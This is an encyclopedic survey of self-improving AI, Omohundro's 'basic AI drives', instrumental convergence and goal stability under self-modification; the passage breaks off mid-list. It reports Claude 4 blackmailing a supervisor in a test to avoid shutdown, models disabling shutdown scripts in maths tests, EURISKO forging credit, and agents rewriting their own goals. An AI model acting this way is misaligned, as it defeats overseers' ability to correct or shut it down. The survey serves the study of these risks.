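# Self-improving AI and the social settings proposed to keep it aligned with human values

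## What self-improving AI is and where the social proposal began

A self-improving AI system models and observes its own operation and changes itself to perform better. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Self-improving systems pose a particular difficulty for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend them to have. Even if engineers test a system carefully, it may later rewrite the parts they tested.

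Most proposals for dealing with this focus on the design of the system. Others focus on the society around it: the laws, markets, penalties, overseers and other AI systems that determine what happens when it behaves badly. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro raised both possibilities in 2007, and his talks that autumn also give a usable definition of self-improving AI.

### The ingredients

Omohundro gave the definition on 24 October 2007 in a lecture at Stanford, a few months before his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) came out. He started from the poor state of ordinary software. An overflow error had destroyed a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket, and by the estimate he used, programmers on a large project produce about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that machines should write software. A machine that could write and rewrite its own would need:

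1. a formal model of itself, covering its program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on;
2. the ability to generate code and run it;
3. the ability to watch its own execution and learn from what it observes;
4. the ability to reason about changes it might make to itself;
5. the power to change every aspect of itself.

If a program kept receiving the same few inputs, a system with these abilities could detect the repetition, calculate that storing the answers would use a little memory but save a lot of time, and rewrite the program to store them. Plenty of software already does something like this in a small way, but Omohundro's system could change every part of itself, including the part that determines what counts as an improvement. He told the audience that no such system existed in 2007, though he knew of at least five groups trying to build one.

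### Four processes with similar names

Some of what people loosely call "self-improvement" is ordinary machine learning, in which a training procedure that people wrote adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it did not change the procedure its programmers had written for learning from those games.

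Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, parameters, memory or goals, whether or not the change helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good example because its developers measured whether its changes helped. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead.

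Their system begins with one coding agent, a language model wrapped in a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the procedure picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. That agent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature it lacks and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes a coding test, and it enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system meets only part of Omohundro's definition, because the language model's parameters and the procedure for picking parents and keeping the archive never changed.

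Recursive self-improvement is a stricter notion that requires each improvement to also make the system better at producing the next one. Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine qualifies is debatable. Zhang and colleagues reason that rewriting an agent's code is a coding task, so a better coder should be a better rewriter. They also ran a control in which the original agent did all the rewriting, and the control did worse. This is some evidence of recursion within narrow bounds, but not of accelerating gains. An agent's coding score is also an indirect measure of how good its descendants will be. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by guiding the search with a score for an agent's whole line of descent, or "clade".

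A Chinese overview for general readers, Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), is more sceptical and finds no public evidence that improved systems have become better improvers. Its strongest example is AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, with gains on tasks it had not seen before. Nobody has shown that the later versions are better at making further versions.

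Most of what goes on inside AI companies is AI-assisted research, in which AI systems do part of the work while people set the goals and decide what goes into the next model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score the results. Google DeepMind reported that one program AlphaEvolve found sped up part of the training of Gemini models. This is a kind of self-improvement loop, but it still depends on Google's engineers.

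### How far it had come by late 2026

Most figures on AI doing AI research come from the companies that sell the AI. In July 2026, OpenAI published self-improvement scores alongside its GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The test covers tasks such as debugging research systems, tuning the code that runs on graphics chips and running machine-learning experiments. OpenAI has not released the full set of problems, their weights or the formula that combines them. Huxiu warns that the 57.9% is therefore not a pass rate, let alone a measure of how close recursive self-improvement is to completion.

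Anthropic said on 17 September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In its own post, the company put the share at under 1% in February and said it had used its own models to make the ratings. None of the work was rated fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*).

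Neither number measures whether AI is making AI progress faster, which is the most important question here. An earlier Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, had found no sustained twofold acceleration. On 5 November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside estimate very close to twofold.

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews, computing data and results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on the company's own benchmark index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it called that share highly uncertain. METR ruled out growth in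 computing power as the explanation. The confidence interval includes two, so the result does not strictly refute the earlier finding, but it makes that finding look out of date.

The 1.9 figure warrants caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and the years before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In informal polls at the company, some employees thought that the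 latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that an individual's speed at a task can increase far more than the pace of the whole enterprise.

According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the key stages of training, but also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next year. A later and much weaker report, The Random Archivist's *2027*, comes from a personal blog. It said in November that OpenAI had rated a new model, Astra 6.2, "High" in AI self-improvement.

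Some researchers doubt that the experiments so far will lead to full recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 a group in China proposed five levels of self-improvement, from development that people control to systems that improve their own process of improvement. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, Peter Bentley of University College London responded by pointing out that programs have improved through feedback for decades. He thinks it is far harder to build an AI that conducts research alone, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. METR's finding is compatible with that doubt, because a company can move twice as fast with AI assistants and still be far from building an AI that needs no staff.

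### Alignment and utility

To discuss whether a system has the right goals, one needs a precise way to write goals down. Omohundro took his from economics. A utility function, U, gives each possible future a number, higher for futures that the agent prefers. The agent also has beliefs, which give the probability P(f | a) that a future f will follow if it takes an action a. The expected utility of the action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

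EU(a) = Σ P(f | a) × U(f), summed over all possible futures f.

A rational agent, in the economist's sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility, observes what happens and updates its beliefs. For example, a chess program's utility might be the number of games it will win. If one tournament offers a 90% chance of ten wins and otherwise none, its expected utility is 9. If another offers a 40% chance of twenty wins and otherwise none, its expected utility is 8, so the program enters the first.

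The formula separates beliefs (P) from preferences (U). Learning more about the world makes P more accurate but doesn't change U, so a system can become far more capable and still pursue the wrong goal, only more effectively. The chess program's utility function contains nothing about people, and Omohundro argued that almost any such goal would lead to drives, or subgoals, that its programmers never wrote, such as self-preservation.

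Rewarding a system for the right thing is also hard. Huxiu recounts that EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981, began forging contributions in the list that recorded who had made each discovery. The list was meant to track useful work, but forging entries was easier than doing that work.

Today's language models have no explicit utility function, so for them the formula is an idealisation. Omohundro claimed that a system which keeps removing its own inefficiencies will end up acting as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its original architecture. He warned that if designers do not choose the utility function, the system will settle on one itself.

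### Two points of leverage

Omohundro presented this analysis on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which drew about 1,000 people. Most of the talk explained why self-improving systems would come to act as rational economic agents, and which drives would follow. He discussed the choice of utility function and the human values that designers might build in only towards the end. In the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) went further and asked how people could keep the technology in line with their values. He answered that they have "leverage both in designing the initial systems and in creating the social context".

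The formula for expected utility shows why there might be two ways to influence an agent. Designers choose U. Society cannot set U directly, but it can change what follows from an action, and so change P(f | a) for any agent whose beliefs are accurate. If theft reliably leads to punishment, it has a lower expected utility even for an agent that does not care about its victims.

In a talk on 4 November, Omohundro put it less evenly, saying that because a self-improving system can change everything else about itself, "the utility function is really the only lever that we have". A few minutes later he described a society that punishes bad behaviour. The two remarks are consistent if social pressure changes only how an agent pursues the utility function it already has, and not its ends. On that reading, society can make an indifferent system behave well, but only while the pressure lasts, because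 it cannot make the system care.

That November talk took place at the Foresight Vision Weekend, where Omohundro asked participants to design the year 2030, assuming that self-improving AI and self-replicating nanotechnology had both arrived. He reserved the last half hour for discussion. He offered the United States Constitution as a model, calling it a technology for stopping any individual from gaining too much power. He put questions to the participants, and nobody drafted a text. He asked whether humans should have special rights, whether someone who is half machine keeps them, and whether self-modification should be limited so that an agent may not, for example, delete its own conscience.

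He had answers to some of them. He thought humans would need special rights, because they would otherwise lose out economically to stronger agents. Thoughts should be free, but actions should be limited. No entity should grow beyond a certain size, since a large enough one could take over everything, though he left open what the limit should be and who would set it. He also conceded a point that became central to much of the later debate, that ordinary humans would be too weak to control such systems, so other AIs would have to.

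### Where the social proposal sits among the others

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. They divided the proposals into three categories.

| Category | What it acts on | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
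| Societal proposals | laws, institutions and research policy | legal and economic controls, regulation of research, enhancement of human abilities, a ban on AGI |
| External constraints | the system's access to the world | confinement in a closed environment, AGIs that police other AGIs |
| Internal constraints | the system's own goals and design | systems that only answer questions, systems that learn human values |

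The social settings covered here are the legal, economic and regulatory measures among the societal proposals, and the policing of AIs by other AIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy classify that policing as an external constraint but note that it closely resembles integration with society, since both depend on a community strong enough to stop any one member. Confinement and goal design are technical constraints, and they matter here mainly for what a social arrangement must assume.

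According to the survey, the proposal to integrate AGIs into society depends on many assumptions. Some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, whatever their surroundings, so integration needs strong enforcement. Humans and narrow AI systems could not enforce rules against AGIs for long, so the enforcers would have to be AGIs too, and someone would first have to build them with the right values. The proposal would also fail if a small group of AGIs gained power too quickly for society to respond. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that effort was better spent on safe design, which might work even if that happened.

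The argument is strong against relying on society alone, but it is a weaker reason to put social measures second, because a good design does not reach developers who decline to use it. Sotala and Yampolskiy insist in the same survey that making only some AGIs safe is not enough, and that there must also be a way to ensure that nearly all the others are safe or to stop them from doing serious harm. They also report a more moderate view from Anders Sandberg, who thought it a mistake to rely only on legal and economic controls but expected a strategy to be more robust with them than without them.

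## Why self-improvement is expected to produce common and dangerous drives

Any plan to restrain self-improving systems, whether through their design or the society around them, depends on how they would behave without restraint. Omohundro argued in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that self-improvement makes systems more predictable, even though a system that rewrites itself might seem able to turn into anything. He reasoned that very different designs lose the same kinds of flaw and end up alike.

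### The argument in four premises

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, set out the chain of reasoning most clearly. With the list of drives from the Summit talk added, it runs as follows:

1. Improving itself helps an agent with almost any goal.
2. A self-improving agent looks for flaws that waste its resources and removes them.
3. An agent without such flaws acts as if it maximised expected utility.
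4. An agent that maximises expected utility tends towards efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources and creativity, unless its utility function counts against them.

Self-improvement helps with almost any goal because one change to an agent's design affects everything it does afterwards. A chess program that doubles the speed of its search will play better in every later game. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own code. If the agent stood to gain, it would look for a way around the lock. It might build a second system with the new design, hire someone else to act for it, or run improved code on top of the code it cannot change.

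Existing systems don't settle whether he was right. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code because its developers built it to do so, not because it worked out that a rewrite would serve some further goal. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the premise that AI systems would seek to improve themselves. Whether they would depends partly on whether their goals would survive the change.

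### Preferences that lose money

Omohundro used "flaw" to mean anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. His simplest example is circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each move costs $5, which the agent is willing to pay. It starts in Palo Alto and pays $5 to reach San Francisco, $5 to reach Berkeley and $5 to get back. It has lost $15 and nothing else has changed, so it has the same reason to set off again.

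Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, because a taxi driver who knew the agent's preferences could collect fares until the agent had no money left. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need U(San Francisco) > U(Palo Alto), U(Berkeley) > U(San Francisco) and U(Palo Alto) > U(Berkeley), which together imply that U(Palo Alto) is greater than itself. The agent can stop the loss by ranking the three cities in a single order.

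An agent can also lose money by holding inconsistent beliefs. Suppose it gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60% chance of winning. It will pay $6 for a ticket that returns $10 if the first horse wins, and $6 for the same ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes $12 and pays out $10, so the agent loses $2 whichever horse wins. To avoid this kind of loss, the agent needs probabilities that add up to 100%.

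The expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 and others later extended, generalises these examples. It starts from rules that a rational agent should obey. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that a messy AI system would happen to obey them, so he recast the theorem in terms of losses, arguing that an agent that breaks the rules will lose something in some situation.

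Animals have flaws of this kind as well. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out. Evolution repairs a flaw only when it is already reducing survival or reproduction. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, pointed out that economic competition has the same limit, since rivals exploit only the mistakes they have found. A self-improving system could examine its own design, consider situations it has never met and repair the flaw in advance, though Omohundro added that the repair must not require too many resources.

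### Four drives and a chess machine

The four drives arise because nearly every goal requires resources. Efficiency means getting more from the resources an agent already has. If an extra megabyte of memory would speed up one part of a program by three seconds and losing it would slow another part by only one, the agent moves the megabyte, and it keeps moving memory until no transfer helps. Self-preservation keeps the agent around to use its resources, and acquisition brings in more. Creativity finds new ways to turn resources into utility, and Omohundro hoped it might lead to music and poetry. He traced most of the frightening scenarios to acquisition, because an agent that cares only about its goal has no objection to stealing resources.

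Omohundro's standard example is a machine whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. Suppose it expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, and none if its owner unplugs it tonight. Letting the owner unplug it has an expected utility of 0, while trying to block the owner with a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of 50. Even a 1% chance would beat doing nothing, because nothing in the utility function counts against the attempt. The machine doesn't need to fear death to resist being unplugged. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed the reasoning easily, while some adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him.

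Omohundro (2013) extended the example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the owner keeps coming back, the machine gains by killing the owner, because a utility function that counts only chess games gives no weight to murder. More computing power and some money for chess tutors would also help, so the machine has reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives because an agent will have them "unless explicitly counteracted". An agent that resists one gives up some utility. Suppose a chess program expects nine wins using its own computer and twelve if it also steals time on other people's computers, so that refusing to steal means three fewer wins. If its designers subtract five wins' worth of utility for theft, stealing is worth only seven and the program refuses, but if they subtract only two, stealing is worth ten and the program steals.

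The word "drive" can also suggest an urge like those people feel. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with a wide range of final goals. He also noted that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals continues to exist.

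Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program only searches positions on a board, and that its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would never lead it to consider whether it might be unplugged. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro had in mind systems that model themselves and the world they run in. The chess example works only if the machine knows that someone can switch it off, can act to prevent that, and values games it would play later.

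### A formal model of resource acquisition

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into mathematics. They divided the universe into n regions, each in some state, and let the agent act in every region at each step. The resources it holds determine which actions it can take, and an action can use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region:

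U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Of all the plans it could carry out, it chooses one with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that, under fairly general conditions, this indifference does not keep the people living there safe. Suppose the agent can extract resources from the region without any lasting loss to itself, and those resources would let it reach a higher total value elsewhere than it could by taking nothing from the region. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.

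Making the agent care a little about the region does not help much. Let Δ be the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states. If the resources can raise the total elsewhere above u + Δ, every optimal plan still takes them.

A small version of the paper's example shows why. Region A holds four bits, 1100, and the agent scores one point for each 1. Region H, where people live, holds 1111, but the agent scores nothing for those bits. It can destroy any bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit to flip a bit. If it leaves H alone, it can at best destroy one of the zeros in A and flip the other, for three points. It therefore destroys two bits in H, which gives it enough energy to flip both zeros in A and score four.

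Now suppose the agent scores 0.2 for each 1 in H. It loses 0.4 and gains 1 by destroying two of them, so it still destroys them. If it scored 0.6 for each, it would lose 1.2, so it would leave the ones alone. That protects the people in H only if they also like ones. If they preferred zeros, the agent would destroy or flip nearly all of their zeros, because it acts on its own values for H, not theirs.

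The model also has a consequence for trade, and so for any proposal that relies on society. Some writers had expected intelligent agents to cooperate because they benefit from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that an agent will trade with people only while it gains more from trade than from force. They thought it reasonable to assume that trade gains it more as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Space contains far more energy than the Earth, but that does not protect the Earth, because the agent can take both. It would spare the Earth only if taking its resources used up more than it gained, and each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

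The authors admitted that their theorems are not difficult, and the results follow mostly from the assumptions. The model assumes that the agent knows what all its actions will lead to and can find the best plan. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and extra resources never harm the agent. Other agents are treated as part of the environment, and the agent can predict how they will respond. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own destruction awkward to represent. The model therefore supports the drive to acquire resources much better than it supports self-preservation.

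### Can an agent avoid losses without a utility function?

Several philosophers reject the step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. According to Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) disputes three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises it.

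All three are open to doubt. The threat of exploitation may not lead an agent to repair every flaw, since Omohundro himself allowed that an agent might leave a flaw alone if fixing it took too many resources. An agent with circular preferences about Californian cities also loses nothing if it never has the chance to travel.

Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent without a utility function can avoid money pumps if it lacks preferences between some options, rather than having circular ones. For example, someone might prefer a job at $60,000 to the same job at $55,000, but have no preference between either job and a year at sea. They might swap the better job for the year at sea, then swap the year at sea for the worse job, and end up with $5,000 less. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up is enough to prevent this. Their preferences still fit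 no utility function, because it would have to score the year at sea as equal to both jobs while scoring one job higher than the other.

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* takes the opposite view, as its title indicates. A defender of that view can answer that each use of the rule rules out some options, so after many choices the agent may act much as if it had ranked everything from the start. The extent of this effect is unsettled.

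Some researchers are already trying to build agents with gaps in their preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that built on Thornley's work. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game last longer. The training rewarded agents for showing no preference between longer and shorter games and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

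Thorstad objects that such agents perform much worse, since an ordinary agent would press the button and use the extra time to collect more coins. But by their own preferences, such agents have lost nothing, so they have no obvious flaw to repair. Nobody knows whether a much more capable system that could rewrite its preferences would leave the gap in place.

The theorem allows any utility function, so it cannot by itself predict what an agent will do. If the traveller from Palo Alto enjoys driving, $15 a loop may be a fair price, and someone who sees only the journeys cannot tell whether the traveller is making a mistake or enjoying the drive. To derive the four drives from expected utility, one must also assume that the agent cares about lasting outcomes in the world and that more resources would help it produce them. These assumptions are plausible for systems that companies build to complete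 long tasks, but they do not follow from the theorem.

### How strong is the convergence?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that the agent is rational and asks what it would do if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires as they are. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the idea of convergence, reports that he also finds a bias towards choices that keep more options open, but none towards survival. Gallow concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent protecting itself.

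Gallow's result weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to self-preservation. It doesn't affect the chess machine example, because we know that machine's goal and can work out that shutdown would defeat it. Developers also train systems to finish tasks rather than giving them goals at random. Having a task to finish gives a system a reason to keep running, though developers can train it to accept shutdown too.

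*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that most of the proposed drives are forms of power-seeking, since survival, resources and better thinking all increase an agent's ability to get what it wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it, let alone so far that humanity permanently loses control. For example, he says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can want power without wanting to destroy every rival.

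This is a good answer for agents with strong scruples, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result shows that agents that care only a little will override their scruples when the gain is large enough. The disagreement is therefore about how heavily a system would weigh human welfare against its other goals.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic because he thinks language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the power to act.

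Thorstad also criticises a second family of theorems, which began with work by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Turner and his colleagues considered the different ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach. An agent that is off stays off, so shutdown leads to a single state, while staying on leads to many. Under most assignments, the best state is therefore one that the agent can reach only by staying on.

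In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. The same counting argument would predict that most agents choose Dreamland. If that prediction seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that those states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to whether an agent would resist shutdown.

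### Tests on current models

Some language models released in 2025 did avoid shutdown in tests. In one fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

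The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt clarified that shutdown took priority over the current task, but it fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Researchers disagree about what this means. When a DeepMind team told three models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the team explained that the shutdown would wipe the models so that a more capable system could replace them. If the models had been trying to survive, that explanation should have made them resist harder. Thorstad concludes that the original instructions were unclear, and that the study provides little evidence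 about a system whose operators request shutdown plainly and give their reasons. He adds that most of the thirteen models showed little resistance and that no run involved serious harm.

The ambiguity does not fully answer Omohundro's argument, though. His chess machine, too, resists being shut down only because it has games left to win. A model that disables a shutdown script in order to finish its maths problems is doing something similar on a small scale. But DeepMind found that a few clear sentences were enough to remove the behaviour in these models. That makes it much weaker than the drive Omohundro described, which would persist under any instruction that left the goal unchanged. The models were also much less capable than the systems he had in mind, and the maths test did not involve self-modification.

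Thorstad gives another reason to expect clear requests to work. When people ask a system to shut down, they give it evidence that continuing may do harm. If the system cares about harm, or about what people want, it then has a new reason to comply. The chess machine would learn from the same request only that its owner was about to turn it off.

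## Whether a system's goals survive its own changes

A clear request to shut down works only on a system that cares what people want, and a self-improving system could rewrite itself so that it no longer does. Omohundro thought such a system would have strong reasons to keep its goals unchanged. In his talk of 4 November 2007, he pointed out that an agent can judge a new utility function only by its current one.

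Suppose the chess machine expects to win 100 more games, and an engineer offers to replace its goal with stamp collecting, after which it would collect a million stamps. The machine evaluates the offer with its present utility function, which counts only chess wins, so keeping the goal is worth 100 and replacing it is worth 0.

Omohundro compared a machine considering a change to its utility function with a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. The person may foresee being blissful as an addict and still refuse, because by their present standards it would be a terrible life. Omohundro also expected the machine to protect its utility function from other agents and from accidental damage.

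The machine might still take some risks with its goal. Suppose an upgrade would double its wins from 100 to 200 but has a 10% chance of erasing its goal of winning at chess. With the upgrade, it can expect 0.9 × 200 = 180 wins, so it accepts. It would refuse only if the chance of losing the goal were above 50%.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on how an agent values the future. In their model, each action affects the world and sets the agent's utility function, or its policy (its rule for choosing actions), for the next step. The agent can make any change at any time.

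Each step is worth between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future, multiplying the value of a step k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is below 1. Its expected total is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The paper compares three agents:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep following its present policy whatever changes it makes to itself.
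- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it takes into account that a changed policy will choose its later actions.

The paper's example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program earns 0.5 per step while it plays properly. Once it no longer cares about winning, it earns nothing by the original standard. The three agents then value their options as follows:

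| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because its future self will then rate everything as perfect. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is always an optimal choice for it. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its imaginary success, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone switches it off.

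The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, so it may change itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock without foreseeing that a damaged computer will make worse decisions.

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the rewrite. The 0.5 in its row comes from the move it makes during the rewrite, and after that it expects to win nothing. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy such an agent later adopts will serve the original utility function as well as its first policy would have. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

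Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to an agent that foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present goals. Learning more about itself would normally correct the ignorant agent's mistake, but the hedonistic agent rewrites its goal even if it correctly predicts how its new self will behave. Everitt and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise reward, can create an incentive to rewrite the goal.

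The theorem about realistic agents is less impressive than it may sound. The paper calls the agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent chooses its actions by the same standard used to measure that performance. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess program could keep its goal and still make the chessboard software report wins that never happened.

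The model also assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a system's gains from trial and error will level off if its model of itself is too coarse to predict its own behaviour.

### How goals can change anyway

Omohundro allowed for "some very obscure cases" in which a utility function refers to itself. For example, designers might give the chess machine one point for each win and 150 points for acquiring some goal other than chess. If it expects to win 100 games by keeping its goal, its current utility function favors giving up chess. People have preferences like this too, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

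Everitt and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves. Designers could also use self-reference to protect a goal, by subtracting utility whenever the system modifies itself. But that would also discourage useful changes, and a rule that exempts only those may be hard to write.

A goal's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. Omohundro imagined a system that decides "green" was never a good concept and replaces it with "blue-green" and "yellow-green". If its goal was to keep a lawn green, it now has to decide which of the two counts. He thought a fully rational system would have settled the question in advance, but doubted that any real system could be so thorough.

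Imperfect reasoning is probably a more common problem. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent make small mistakes. Its "ε-optimiser" may choose any plan whose expected value, at the time of the choice, is within ε of the best plan's.

Discounting can turn this small error into a large one. A loss of δ at step t counts at the start as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, so an agent that accepts a loss of ε at the start may adopt a policy that loses as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t.

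Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the agent can lose at most 10. In the worst case, it loses about 0.1 from step 23 onwards, about 1 from step 45 onwards, and the full 10 from step 67 onwards. An agent with the same ε that cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.01 from any step onwards, because the limit applies to every new choice it makes.

Errors of knowledge don't grow like this. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. Its goal is slightly wrong, but it has no reason to move further from the right one. Tětek and colleagues found the same for agents with slightly wrong beliefs and for agents that discount the future too heavily.

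These are worst cases, so they do not imply that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody steps in to correct it. The speed of the decline depends on the discount factor γ, and at 0.99 the agent needs more than 900 steps to lose everything. But the result shows that a designer cannot assume a theorem about perfect agents holds approximately for nearly perfect ones.

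### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent that improves itself passes its goals to a successor that may be smarter than it is. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would hardly be smarter, so the agent has to trust the way the successor makes decisions without checking each one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this problem under the name "Vingean reflection".

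Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve further ones, like a pattern of tiles. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. The difficulty arises in four steps:

1. The parent designs a successor that will also act only on proofs of safety, using the same logical system as the parent.
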